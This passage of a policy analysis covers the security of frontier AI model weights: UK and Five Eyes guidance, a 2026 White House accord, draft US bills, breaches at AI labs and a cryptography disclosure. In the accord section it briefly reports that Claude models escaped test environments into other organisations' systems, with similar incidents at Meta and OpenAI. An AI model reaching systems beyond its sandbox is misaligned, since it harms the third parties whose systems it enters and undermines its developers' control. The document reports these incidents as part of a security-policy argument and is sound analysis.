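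DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, produced with the NCSC and published on 31 January 2025, sets out 13 principles covering AI systems from design to disposal. Most apply as much to an ordinary business's chatbot as to a frontier model. The Code requires developers to protect model weights proportionately where the weights could be confidential. Developers should also keep an inventory of their assets, control access to their models, and separate their development and tuning environments. If they offer a model to outside customers through an interface, they should apply controls, such as query rate limits, that make the model harder to reverse-engineer. These controls could also slow distillation, which most of the early texts on weight security ignore.

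The code's test is whether the weights could be confidential, regardless of how dangerous the model is. A company's secret sales-forecasting model would qualify, but a powerful hacking model whose developer had published the weights would not. This test is better suited to protecting property than to preventing cyberattacks. The word "proportionate" does allow developers to take danger into account. A developer that has read AISI's results could reasonably conclude that its weights need stronger protection than before, while another could read the same results and decide that its existing arrangements are already proportionate. The code doesn't specify a class of attacker that the protections must stop, so an outsider would find it hard to prove either developer wrong.

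The code uses "shall" for its requirements, but it is voluntary, and the government can't fine a company for ignoring it. In May 2025, the NCSC said the code would form the basis of a global standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which published a technical specification based on it that year. A standard isn't binding by itself either, but customers can require it in contracts, and assessors can check companies against it. This could make the standard stronger than the 2023 paper, although the paper was aimed more directly at frontier developers.

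In 2026, British officials directed most of their new advice to organisations that might be attacked. After testing Mythos Preview in April, AISI recommended security updates, access controls and thorough logging. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, its response to Zero Energy, on the same day as AISI's results. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC advised organisations to remove unnecessary systems from the internet, repair the rest within hours rather than days, and replace equipment they can't monitor. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the NCSC also urged them to revisit their risk assessments.

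The evidence of AI cyber capability has grown much stronger, but the demands on the companies that hold the weights have not visibly increased. AISI is part of DSIT, the department that issued the code, so DSIT could connect the evidence to the code without a committee or treaty. It could revise the code so that a given result in AISI's cyber ranges called for a given level of security, and it would have better measurements to work from than the drafters of any earlier rule.

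### Why the government relies on guidance

In its February 2024 response to a consultation on AI regulation, the Conservative government accepted that binding measures would eventually be necessary, but argued that measures introduced too soon might miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. That concern was reasonable when models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. It is weaker now that AISI can measure the risk directly, although the speed of progress is still a reason not to fix technical details in statute. Labour won the July 2024 election promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the code it issued in 2025 was voluntary.

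Launching the annual review, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said the danger came from old weaknesses that AI lets attackers find and exploit on a huge scale, rather than from new methods of attack. On this view, the government can help most by getting those weaknesses repaired. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) lists £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities in infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. A pilot project in the government's own systems had already found hundreds of potential security issues.

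There is a strong case for putting defence first, because a repaired system resists attackers whether they stole their model, downloaded it or rented it through a false account, while weight security only works against theft. The NCSC also believes that defenders will keep a structural advantage if they invest, because they control their own networks. Chismon's September warning is compatible with this view, because he was describing how well defenders could use AI at the time.

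But the NCSC expects a lasting divide between organisations that keep up and a large proportion that don't. Those that fall behind most need the extra time that weight security provides. The two policies support each other, so spending on one does not justify neglecting the other.

British officials already accept that guidance may not be enough to make technology products secure. Martin quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, who wrote in 2025 that companies know how to build secure products but lack sufficient commercial incentives to do so. The government now plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products. Nevo similarly argues that developers lack sufficient incentive to protect model weights because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft. The proposed liability, as Martin describes it, may not cover that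 harm. A hospital attacked with a stolen model would not have been harmed by a defect in a product it bought, so the developer might owe it nothing.

Ministers may also be cautious because the leading frontier developers are mostly American, and AISI needs their cooperation to test models before release or with the safeguards off. When the US government restricted Anthropic's two most capable models in June 2026, AISI lost access to them along with everyone else. A strict British rule on weights could put AISI's access to models at risk, and would be hard to enforce against servers in another country. The government could still attach security conditions to its own purchases of frontier models, or to weights stored in British data centres. These conditions would be easier to enforce and less likely to threaten AISI's access.

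## Joint Five Eyes guidance, 2023 to 2026

The NCSC also writes guidance with its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. In April 2024 these agencies gave organisations detailed advice on protecting model weights, and in June 2026 their leaders warned that frontier AI would transform cyberattacks within months. The advice is not based on what a model could do in an attack, and the warning does not mention weights.

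### The agencies and the force of their guidance

The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing alliance, and most of its cyber agencies belong to a signals intelligence service. The Australian Cyber Security Centre is part of the Australian Signals Directorate, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is part of the Communications Security Establishment. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre is part of the Government Communications Security Bureau, and Britain's is part of GCHQ. The United States takes part through the NSA, an intelligence agency, and CISA, a civilian agency. The FBI often joins them.

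Joint guidance is not binding. The agencies offer it "as is", nobody inspects the organisations that read it, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. It gains force only when someone with more authority adopts it, or when a customer writes a recommendation into a contract that the supplier then has to honour. For example, the *Code of practice for the cyber security of AI*, from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, builds on the joint guidelines of 2023. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) advises organisations to consider security requirements when they draw up contracts for AI products.

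### The guidelines of November 2023

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its *Guidelines for secure AI system development* on 27 November 2023, less than four weeks after the Bletchley summit. CISA and 21 other agencies co-published them, and the 23 agencies came from 18 countries. The countries outside the Five Eyes included France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea, but not China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and RAND were among 17 organisations that contributed.

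The guidelines cover every kind of machine learning. The agencies wrote them mainly for "providers" of AI systems, a term that includes both a frontier developer and a retailer that builds a chatbot on someone else's model.

The agencies say an attacker can copy what a model does by acquiring its weights, or by querying it through an application and reconstructing its behaviour from the answers. To protect the weights, they recommend standard cybersecurity during research as well as after release, including access controls and separate environments for sensitive code and data. To prevent reconstruction, they recommend controls on the query interface that detect and block attempts to extract confidential information. The guidance therefore covered the method behind distillation more than two years before distillation became a major concern in Washington.

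They also want developers to compute a cryptographic hash of the weights as soon as training ends, and to share it. A hash is a short string calculated from the whole file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so customers can recalculate it to check whether anyone has altered the model. This detects tampering but not theft, because copying the file doesn't change it.

The guidelines contain two hints of a reason to protect AI assets other than their value as property. The agencies tell organisations to recognise where their AI assets "represent significant investment and where access to them enables an attacker". The second half probably refers to access that helps someone attack the AI system itself, since the assets include prompts, logs and documentation, but it could refer to someone stealing a model to hack with it.

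The other hint is in the advice on threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how. The agencies expect some threats to grow as attackers increasingly see AI systems as valuable targets, and as AI makes new automated attacks possible. That sentence contains both relevant concerns, but the agencies were describing AI as a tool for attacking AI systems, which is a reason to protect any valuable model, including one with no hacking ability.

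A developer who followed the guidelines closely could still connect a model's cyber capability to the need to protect its weights. The agencies want threat models to cover the effects on "wider society" if someone compromises part of the system. For a model that can write exploits, those effects would include attacks carried out with a stolen copy. But the developer would have to learn of that ability some other way, because the agencies left safety tests outside the guidelines' scope.

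### How the 2024 measures work

The NSA published the second text on 15 April 2024 with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of the other four countries. It expands on the parts of the 2023 guidelines about deploying and running AI systems. The agencies recommend hardened interfaces, hardware protection and isolated storage in a short passage on weights, and encryption and two-person control elsewhere.

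An interface, in this context, is any software through which people or programs reach the weights. The agencies want each one to return only the data that a task needs. Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Each time it chooses the next token, it calculates a score for all of them. An interface that returns every score, at four bytes each, gives the caller:

100,000 × 4 bytes = 400 kilobytes per token

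An API that returns only the chosen token gives the caller about four bytes. The scores for all possible tokens reveal much more about how the model works, so withholding them forces a copier to send many more queries. The agencies say that withholding the scores is meant to inhibit "model inversion", which they later defined as working out details of the training data from a model's outputs. The measure they give as an example therefore protects the training data at least as much as the weights.

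The hardware measures apply "as feasible". An organisation should disable any communication functions that the storage machines don't need, such as wireless cards or spare ports, so that an intruder who gains control of a machine has fewer ways to send the file out. It should also guard against signals leaking from equipment, for instance by shielding a room so that a receiver outside can't pick up radio emissions.

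The agencies recommend isolating the storage of weights "aggressively", and they give three examples of where to keep them:

- a protected storage vault;
- a highly restricted zone, which is a separate part of the network with its own controls at the boundary;
- a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts data without releasing its keys.

Such modules normally hold keys, which are tiny, but a frontier model fills terabytes. The agencies also recommend encrypting the weights and keeping only the key in the module, which is more practical for a large model. A thief who copies the encrypted file can't use it without the key. For archived models, the agencies advise against letting anyone reach both the key and the encrypted file in the same place.

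Even when weights are encrypted in storage, the servers must decrypt them to run the model, so an intruder who reaches those servers while the model is running may be able to read them. RAND recommended confidential computing at SL4 to address this, but the 2024 guidance does not recommend it.

Two-person control means that nobody can reach the weights alone. If 20 employees have access and one of them wants to sell a copy, he has to recruit or deceive one of the other 19, any of whom might report him. Ordinary access rules would let him take the copy by himself. Two-person control also helps against an outsider who has stolen one employee's login details.

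The agencies add general precautions, such as outside testing and a way to cut all incoming connections during a major incident. They set no limits on the data that may leave the system or the number of people with access, and they do not specify what class of attacker the defences must stop. RAND specified all three the following month. The agencies tell organisations to adapt the advice to their own uses and threats, so two organisations could follow it and end up with very different levels of protection.

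### The value of the weights and the people who hold them

In their conclusion, the agencies call weights "a particularly critical component to protect" because they embody the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that went into training, all of which are costly and hard to obtain. Elsewhere they call the weights "the essence of the AI system". This reasoning is based on the cost of replacement, like the definition of critical technical artifacts that Biden adopted six months later, so it applies equally to a hospital's model for reading scans.

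The agencies warn that attackers may "co-opt deployed AI systems and apply them to malicious ends", and they cite the weights as an example of what to protect against both theft and misuse. But they do not specify any malicious end or describe a model that helps someone hack. They could have done so, since the British NCSC had published its first assessment of AI-enabled attacks in January 2024.

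The guidance is mainly for organisations that run AI systems built by somebody else, on their own premises or in a private cloud, rather than for frontier developers. In its press release, the NSA (2024) said the guidance was intended for owners of national security systems and companies in the defence industry. The guidance does not apply to organisations that only use a model through another company's service. It refers developers to the 2023 guidelines, which cover weights in much less detail.

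The most detailed Five Eyes advice on weights therefore goes to organisations that rarely hold the weights most worth stealing. A defence contractor that runs a model on its own machines may well be using an open-weight one. Anyone can download the original weights of such a model, so isolating them protects only the contractor's changes, such as fine-tuning on secret documents.

However, if a developer installs a closed model on a government or contractor's network, stealing that copy would be as harmful as stealing the developer's own. NSPM-11 could lead to more such installations, so the 2024 guidance may be more useful now than when it appeared.

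The guidance can also reach developers through their customers. The agencies tell organisations to require a threat model from the primary developer of any system they deploy, and the 2023 guidelines call for checking a model supplier's security. A large bank could use these recommendations to ask how a developer guards its weights, but the developer could reply with an analysis of the product that omits the servers where it stores the original weights.

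### Data security in 2025

The next joint text, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), has the same authors as the 2024 guidance except for Canada. It is for organisations that use AI in their daily work, and it adds little on weights. The agencies call them "model parameters" and worry about tampering, since someone who alters the training data can change what a model learns. They cite research in which an attacker could buy enough expired web domains to poison one large dataset for as little as $60.

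Two of the recommendations are relevant to weight theft, although the agencies wrote them with data in mind. They advise organisations to protect data during processing, in secure enclaves, as well as in storage and in transit. Applied to weights, this would help protect them while the model is running, when encrypted storage does not. The agencies also warn that attackers can extract sensitive information about the training data from a model. A thief who has the weights can attempt this indefinitely, without query limits or monitoring. An organisation that has trained a model on medical or military records therefore has a reason to guard its weights besides their cost and the model's hacking ability.

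### The leaders' statement of June 2026

The earlier joint texts concerned the security of AI systems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from May, also concerned security, specifically the risks of systems that can plan and act by themselves. On 22 June 2026, the agencies' leaders turned to what attackers could do with AI.

The three-page statement by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) has one signatory each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, and two from the United States, for CISA and the NSA. They predict that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they write, and they warn that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date just as quickly. They also say that AI makes attacks easier for newcomers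 and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

*Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, is more precise about the cause, citing frontier AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and scale. The statement came ten days after the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, but NDTV notes that it names no company or model. It also cites no test results or incidents, although AISI had by then reported that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a whole network.

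The leaders ask organisations to do five things:

1. Limit access and outside connections to their systems, and isolate those that needn't be exposed.
2. Install security updates faster.
3. Deal with old systems that no longer receive support.
4. Restrict who can reach critical systems, and review those permissions regularly.
5. Prepare and test plans for responding to a breach.

They acknowledge that none of this is new, only more urgent. They also encourage organisations to use AI in their own defence.

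These requests are for boards and executives in every kind of organisation. Australia's online version (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026) is labelled for small and medium businesses, large organisations and infrastructure, and government. The leaders include vendors in their closing appeal and want products to be secure by design. AI developers are vendors, but the leaders give them no separate task and do not mention model weights, the theft of models or the security of AI companies.

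Leaving these out makes sense because few of the statement's readers hold frontier weights, while all of them can repair their own systems. The statement does not establish whether Tom Uren was right to conclude that governments can no longer keep powerful offensive AI from malicious users. The leaders write that adversaries already use AI but don't discuss where adversaries get it. They may have preferred to raise weight security privately with the few companies concerned.

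The statement also includes part of an argument for protecting weights. The leaders recognise that some operational systems take a long time to update, and operators of those systems would gain most from the delay that weight security can provide.

### Two documents that never meet

Every agency behind the 2024 guidance, apart from the FBI, had a leader among the signatories in 2026. Even so, the two texts have almost no subject matter in common:

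| | April 2024 guidance | June 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reader | Organisations running AI that others built | Executives in any organisation |
| AI as a means of cyberattack | A general reference to malicious use | The main subject |
| Protection of weights | Isolation, encryption, hardened interfaces, hardware measures, two-person control | Not mentioned |
| Reason to protect weights | The cost of producing them | None |
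| Legal force | None | None |

The 2023 guidelines mention both AI cyber capability and the protection of model weights, but do not cite the first as a reason for the second. America's allies did not join the September 2026 advisory on distillation, which the NSA (2026) lists as the work of the NSA, the FBI and CISA. That advisory was about copying from American companies, which may explain why the American agencies issued it alone.

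The agencies could link AI cyber capability to the protection of model weights without inventing new measures. The first and fourth requests of June 2026, to isolate systems and restrict access to critical ones, already cover much of what a developer should do with the servers that hold its weights. The agencies would need to classify the weights of models with strong cyber capability as critical, extend the 2024 measures to the companies that train those models, and replace "as feasible" with a level of protection that depends on the danger a model poses.

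## Agreements, bills and proposals since September 2026

Between September and December 2026, the White House, Congress and the AI companies considered new terms for governing frontier models. Six companies signed an accord in September that covers cyber capability but apparently not the theft of weights. Several legislative proposals would give the government more say over dangerous models. One of them, a November document called *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would tie graded safeguards to hazard levels that include cyberattack. In the same months, two security incidents at leading developers and a discovery in cryptography gave governments new reasons to ask how the companies protect their models.

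### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order on terminology. The same day, he and six technology executives signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) treats the two documents as separate. The signed pages that Trump posted online are the accord, but *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as part of the order.

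The order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It keeps the existing legal definition for now and gives Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. It does not affect how developers store their models.

The accord has more substance. Sundar Pichai signed it for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the White House commitments of July 2023, were not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

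1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. The risks to monitor include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

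In response to a series of accidents, the companies also promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The promise therefore concerns attacks that a model's developer did not want, and doesn't apply to a spy who steals the weights and deliberately uses them to break into a power company.

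None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires a company to protect its weights from theft. The White House obtained a specific promise to protect weights in 2023, but no means of checking it. That promise was not repeated three years later, when the White House obtained auditors and board committees. The 2023 commitments still stand, and five of the six companies had signed them. The sixth, xAI, has instead accepted a duty in Europe to secure weights by signing the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice.

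The omission weakens the accord because all four of its layers depend on the company controlling the model, and the company has no control over a stolen copy. A company that takes the accord seriously would therefore have good reason to count weight security among its internal controls and ask its auditor to test it.

Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. For example, a hypothetical developer might let 400 employees copy the weights to their laptops. If its list of controls covers only the model's behaviour, its auditor can still truthfully report that every control works.

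The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They could use these meetings to adopt a common level of protection for weights, which would ease the competitive problem that Nevo identified.

### Who oversees the accord

The agreement creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. But Trump promised the same day never to stifle the technology's growth, so he seems in no hurry to codify them. Amodei, who was with him at the White House, said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

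Trump told reporters that he would name someone within days to oversee the agreement. He also said he was considering a board of about ten people (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). This may be the oversight he had promised, though the accord gives no official a right to inspect a company.

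These officials seem well suited to ask companies about weights. Clayton's office shares responsibility under NSPM-11 for helping willing companies secure their technology, and in the spring Vance and Bessent questioned AI executives about the security of their models. If the force does ask, a company can decline to answer.

Outside experts disagreed about the voluntary approach. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California told the Associated Press that the accord tried to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety and security. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that developers should be trusted so much to police themselves after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Liability would directly affect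 weight security if it made a developer pay for attacks carried out with a stolen model. Courts would have to decide how far a company is responsible for a thief's actions, which may be why few proposals rely on liability.

The day before the ceremony, OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. The weights still existed, and a model that its own developer considers unsafe to release needs at least as much protection from theft as one on sale. A promise about controls during "training and deployment" may not clearly cover a model that has been trained but never deployed.

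### Draft laws before Congress

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

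That test is better suited to stopping a dangerous release than to correcting poor storage. If officials learned about the 400 uncontrolled copies and wanted the developer to delete them, they would have to persuade a judge that catastrophe was imminent, even though no thief had yet appeared and the model was working as designed. If they waited for evidence of a theft, a court order against the developer could not recover the stolen copy. A law meant to prevent theft has to let the government act on weak protection alone, as the EU code does.

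Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The revision could matter a great deal because laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish how they protect model weights. If Congress overrode those duties without replacing them, developers would have fewer legal obligations on weight security. A federal law that set a minimum level of protection would clearly improve on all three state laws.

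*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* uses hazard levels rather than a court test. An evaluator tests the model and assigns it a level, which determines the safeguards. A government could apply this to weights by matching each level of cyber capability to a class of attacker that the developer's defences must stop. A model that only helps novices write phishing emails might need protection from criminals, while one that breaks into hardened networks might need protection from states. A developer with weak defences would then fail the standard as soon as its model reached a high enough level, without anyone having to prove that a theft was coming.

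One difficulty with graded rules of this kind is timing. Someone can steal a model's weights before its final tests are complete, so developers would have to prepare for the level they expected the model to reach. They might also need months to build the defences for that level.

The other is that models can pass through the levels quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, never completed AISI's hardest simulated attack, but GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, completed it in every run. If completing that attack had been the threshold for the top level, OpenAI would have had about four months to move from a lower grade of security to the highest. RAND thought in 2024 that defences against the most capable states might take five years. Lawmakers could require companies to build strong defences before they train a model likely to need them, which would make the rule more effective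 but considerably more expensive.

### What the companies ask for

Before the accord, OpenAI had set out its own ideas for legislation in *a blueprint for a federal framework*. The blueprint argues that the US government is well placed to shape global governance of AI because it has resources no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, expertise in cybersecurity and weapons defence, and secure computing environments. RAND thought companies would need much the same resources to keep out the most capable states.

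The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated critique of OpenAI's blueprint, argues that the obligations the blueprint lists must be met in sequence and depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. It makes this point about severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and conditions on government purchases. The same problem arises with protecting model weights. Before an auditor can judge whether a company's protection is adequate, somebody has to measure how dangerous the model is and then decide which attackers the protection must stop. A law that starts with the audit leaves both questions to the auditor or the company.

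In October, OpenAI published another blueprint, on empowering cyber defenders. Giving defenders better tools complements weight security by reducing the harm a stolen model can do. It also suits OpenAI commercially, because the company sells models that defenders can use, while stronger protection for weights mostly costs it money.

Amodei's more demanding proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls for legislation requiring frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

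The waiting period depends heavily on weight security. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and agrees not to use it for AI research until 30 May, 90 days later. If a foreign laboratory steals the weights on 10 March, it can start using the model at once and gain 81 days of research that the developer has given up. The better the model is at research, the more those days are worth. A rule that slows careful developers without protecting their weights could therefore help whoever steals the weights.

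Two of Amodei's other ideas could directly improve the protection of model weights. An evaluator working inside a laboratory could count how many employees can copy the weights and check whether the company's stated limits are real, which outsiders can't learn from a redacted framework. The evaluator wouldn't need permission to copy the weights. A government with power over training could also refuse to let a company build a model that the company was not ready to protect. Once the model has been trained, the state can no longer prevent the weights from existing. This idea resembles paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, except that an official would make the decision instead of the company.

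### Whose interests the rules would serve

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, so the charge concerns more than one company.

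One version of the charge is that large companies ask for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Strong weight security would be expensive, because RAND's SL4 calls for physically separate storage and specialised hardware, which a company with billions in revenue can pay for and a start-up usually can't. Rules on weights could also favour companies that keep their models closed, if lawmakers later restricted competing open releases. Lawmakers can limit this effect by applying the duty only to models with exceptional cyber capability. The very few companies that can afford to train such a model should also be able to afford to protect it.

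Capture can also mean that companies write rules weak enough to suit themselves, which is closer to what safety advocates said about Anthropic's leaked bill. A lenient bill would do little to keep out competitors, so it fits poorly with the claim that Anthropic wanted regulation chiefly for that purpose. But if the company was trying to avoid strict oversight, it is hard to explain why Amodei called a month later for powers to block training. Anthropic may have changed its position after the criticism, or judged that Congress would pass only a modest bill.

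AI companies also want the administration's support for new data centres, which many communities oppose. The Straits Times also reports that Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, however, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. A voluntary accord lets the companies respond to that concern without accepting penalties.

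A rule can be good even if it favours the company that proposed it. A requirement to keep weights off laptops, for example, would protect the public even if that company already met it and its competitors did not. A better test of a rule is whether it specifies which attackers to defend against, lets outsiders check the defences and applies to the company that drafted it.

### Two incidents at the laboratories

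In October, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026) reports that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

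The intrusion is evidence that a small company with AI agents can get into part of a leading developer's network through a supplier. It also supports the concern that AI help makes RAND's classification of attackers less reliable.

It is much weaker evidence about the weights themselves. A well-run developer separates office software from the servers that hold its models, and Cathedral did not show that it could get from one to the other. A spy might still use salary records and messages to find an employee who has access to the weights and a reason to take a bribe. The evidence suggests that one outer layer of security failed, which makes the inner layers more important.

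In the other incident, on 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign of access to model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to Ifeng. The accusation does not prove espionage, let alone work for a foreign state.

If the accusation is true, the device could have captured plans, security arrangements or the training techniques that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. It could not have captured the weights, because a trillion numbers are too many to read aloud in a meeting. Encryption and limits on outgoing data would not have stopped the bugging. Searching rooms and vetting staff might have, and those measures also protect the weights, because an employee willing to bug a meeting might be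 willing to copy a file.

The state laws would not have required either incident to be reported as a theft of weights, even if all the laws had been in force. Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own accounts of what the intruder and the employee had accessed, and no public body is known to have checked those accounts.

### The cryptography statement of December

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed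 to resist future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

This is an unusually direct case for protecting weights on cyber grounds. The companies can leave their methods unpublished, but a model that found a weakness once can probably find it again. Someone who stole the weights could ask the model repeatedly, with no one to refuse the request. Until the world replaces the affected cryptography, stealing the weights is in effect a way to steal the methods.

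They aren't the only copy, and the others are easier to steal. As plain text, a 20-page proof takes up about 60 kilobytes. Under RAND's example limit for SL4, which allows a one-terabyte model to send out about 1.6 kilobytes per second:

60 kilobytes ÷ 1.6 kilobytes per second ≈ 38 seconds

Copying the weights at that rate would take 20 years. An employee could also memorize the main idea and leave with it. The companies therefore have to guard the weights, the model's written answers and the researchers who read those answers.

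The discovery may also matter for protecting the weights. Developers encrypt weights in storage and when moving them between sites. If the weaknesses affect the algorithms used to exchange encryption keys, a state that recorded such a transfer might be able to decrypt it later. The companies have not said whether this is possible, but the risk would give them a good reason to switch early.

The published official advice concerned the cryptography. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use, and it too saw no immediate threat. The closest thing to an official response about the models was VandeHei's report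 that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work, which is the danger that weight security is meant to prevent. No agency publicly attached a security requirement to the models that had made the discovery.

Here too, protecting model weights can only delay others from finding the weaknesses. Two companies found them independently, so a third could do the same without stealing anything. In AISI's tests, open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, but the gap in mathematics may be different. If it is similar, open-weight models might find the same weaknesses between April and July 2027, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish changing their own systems. Hospitals, small banks and local governments will probably take longer to change theirs.
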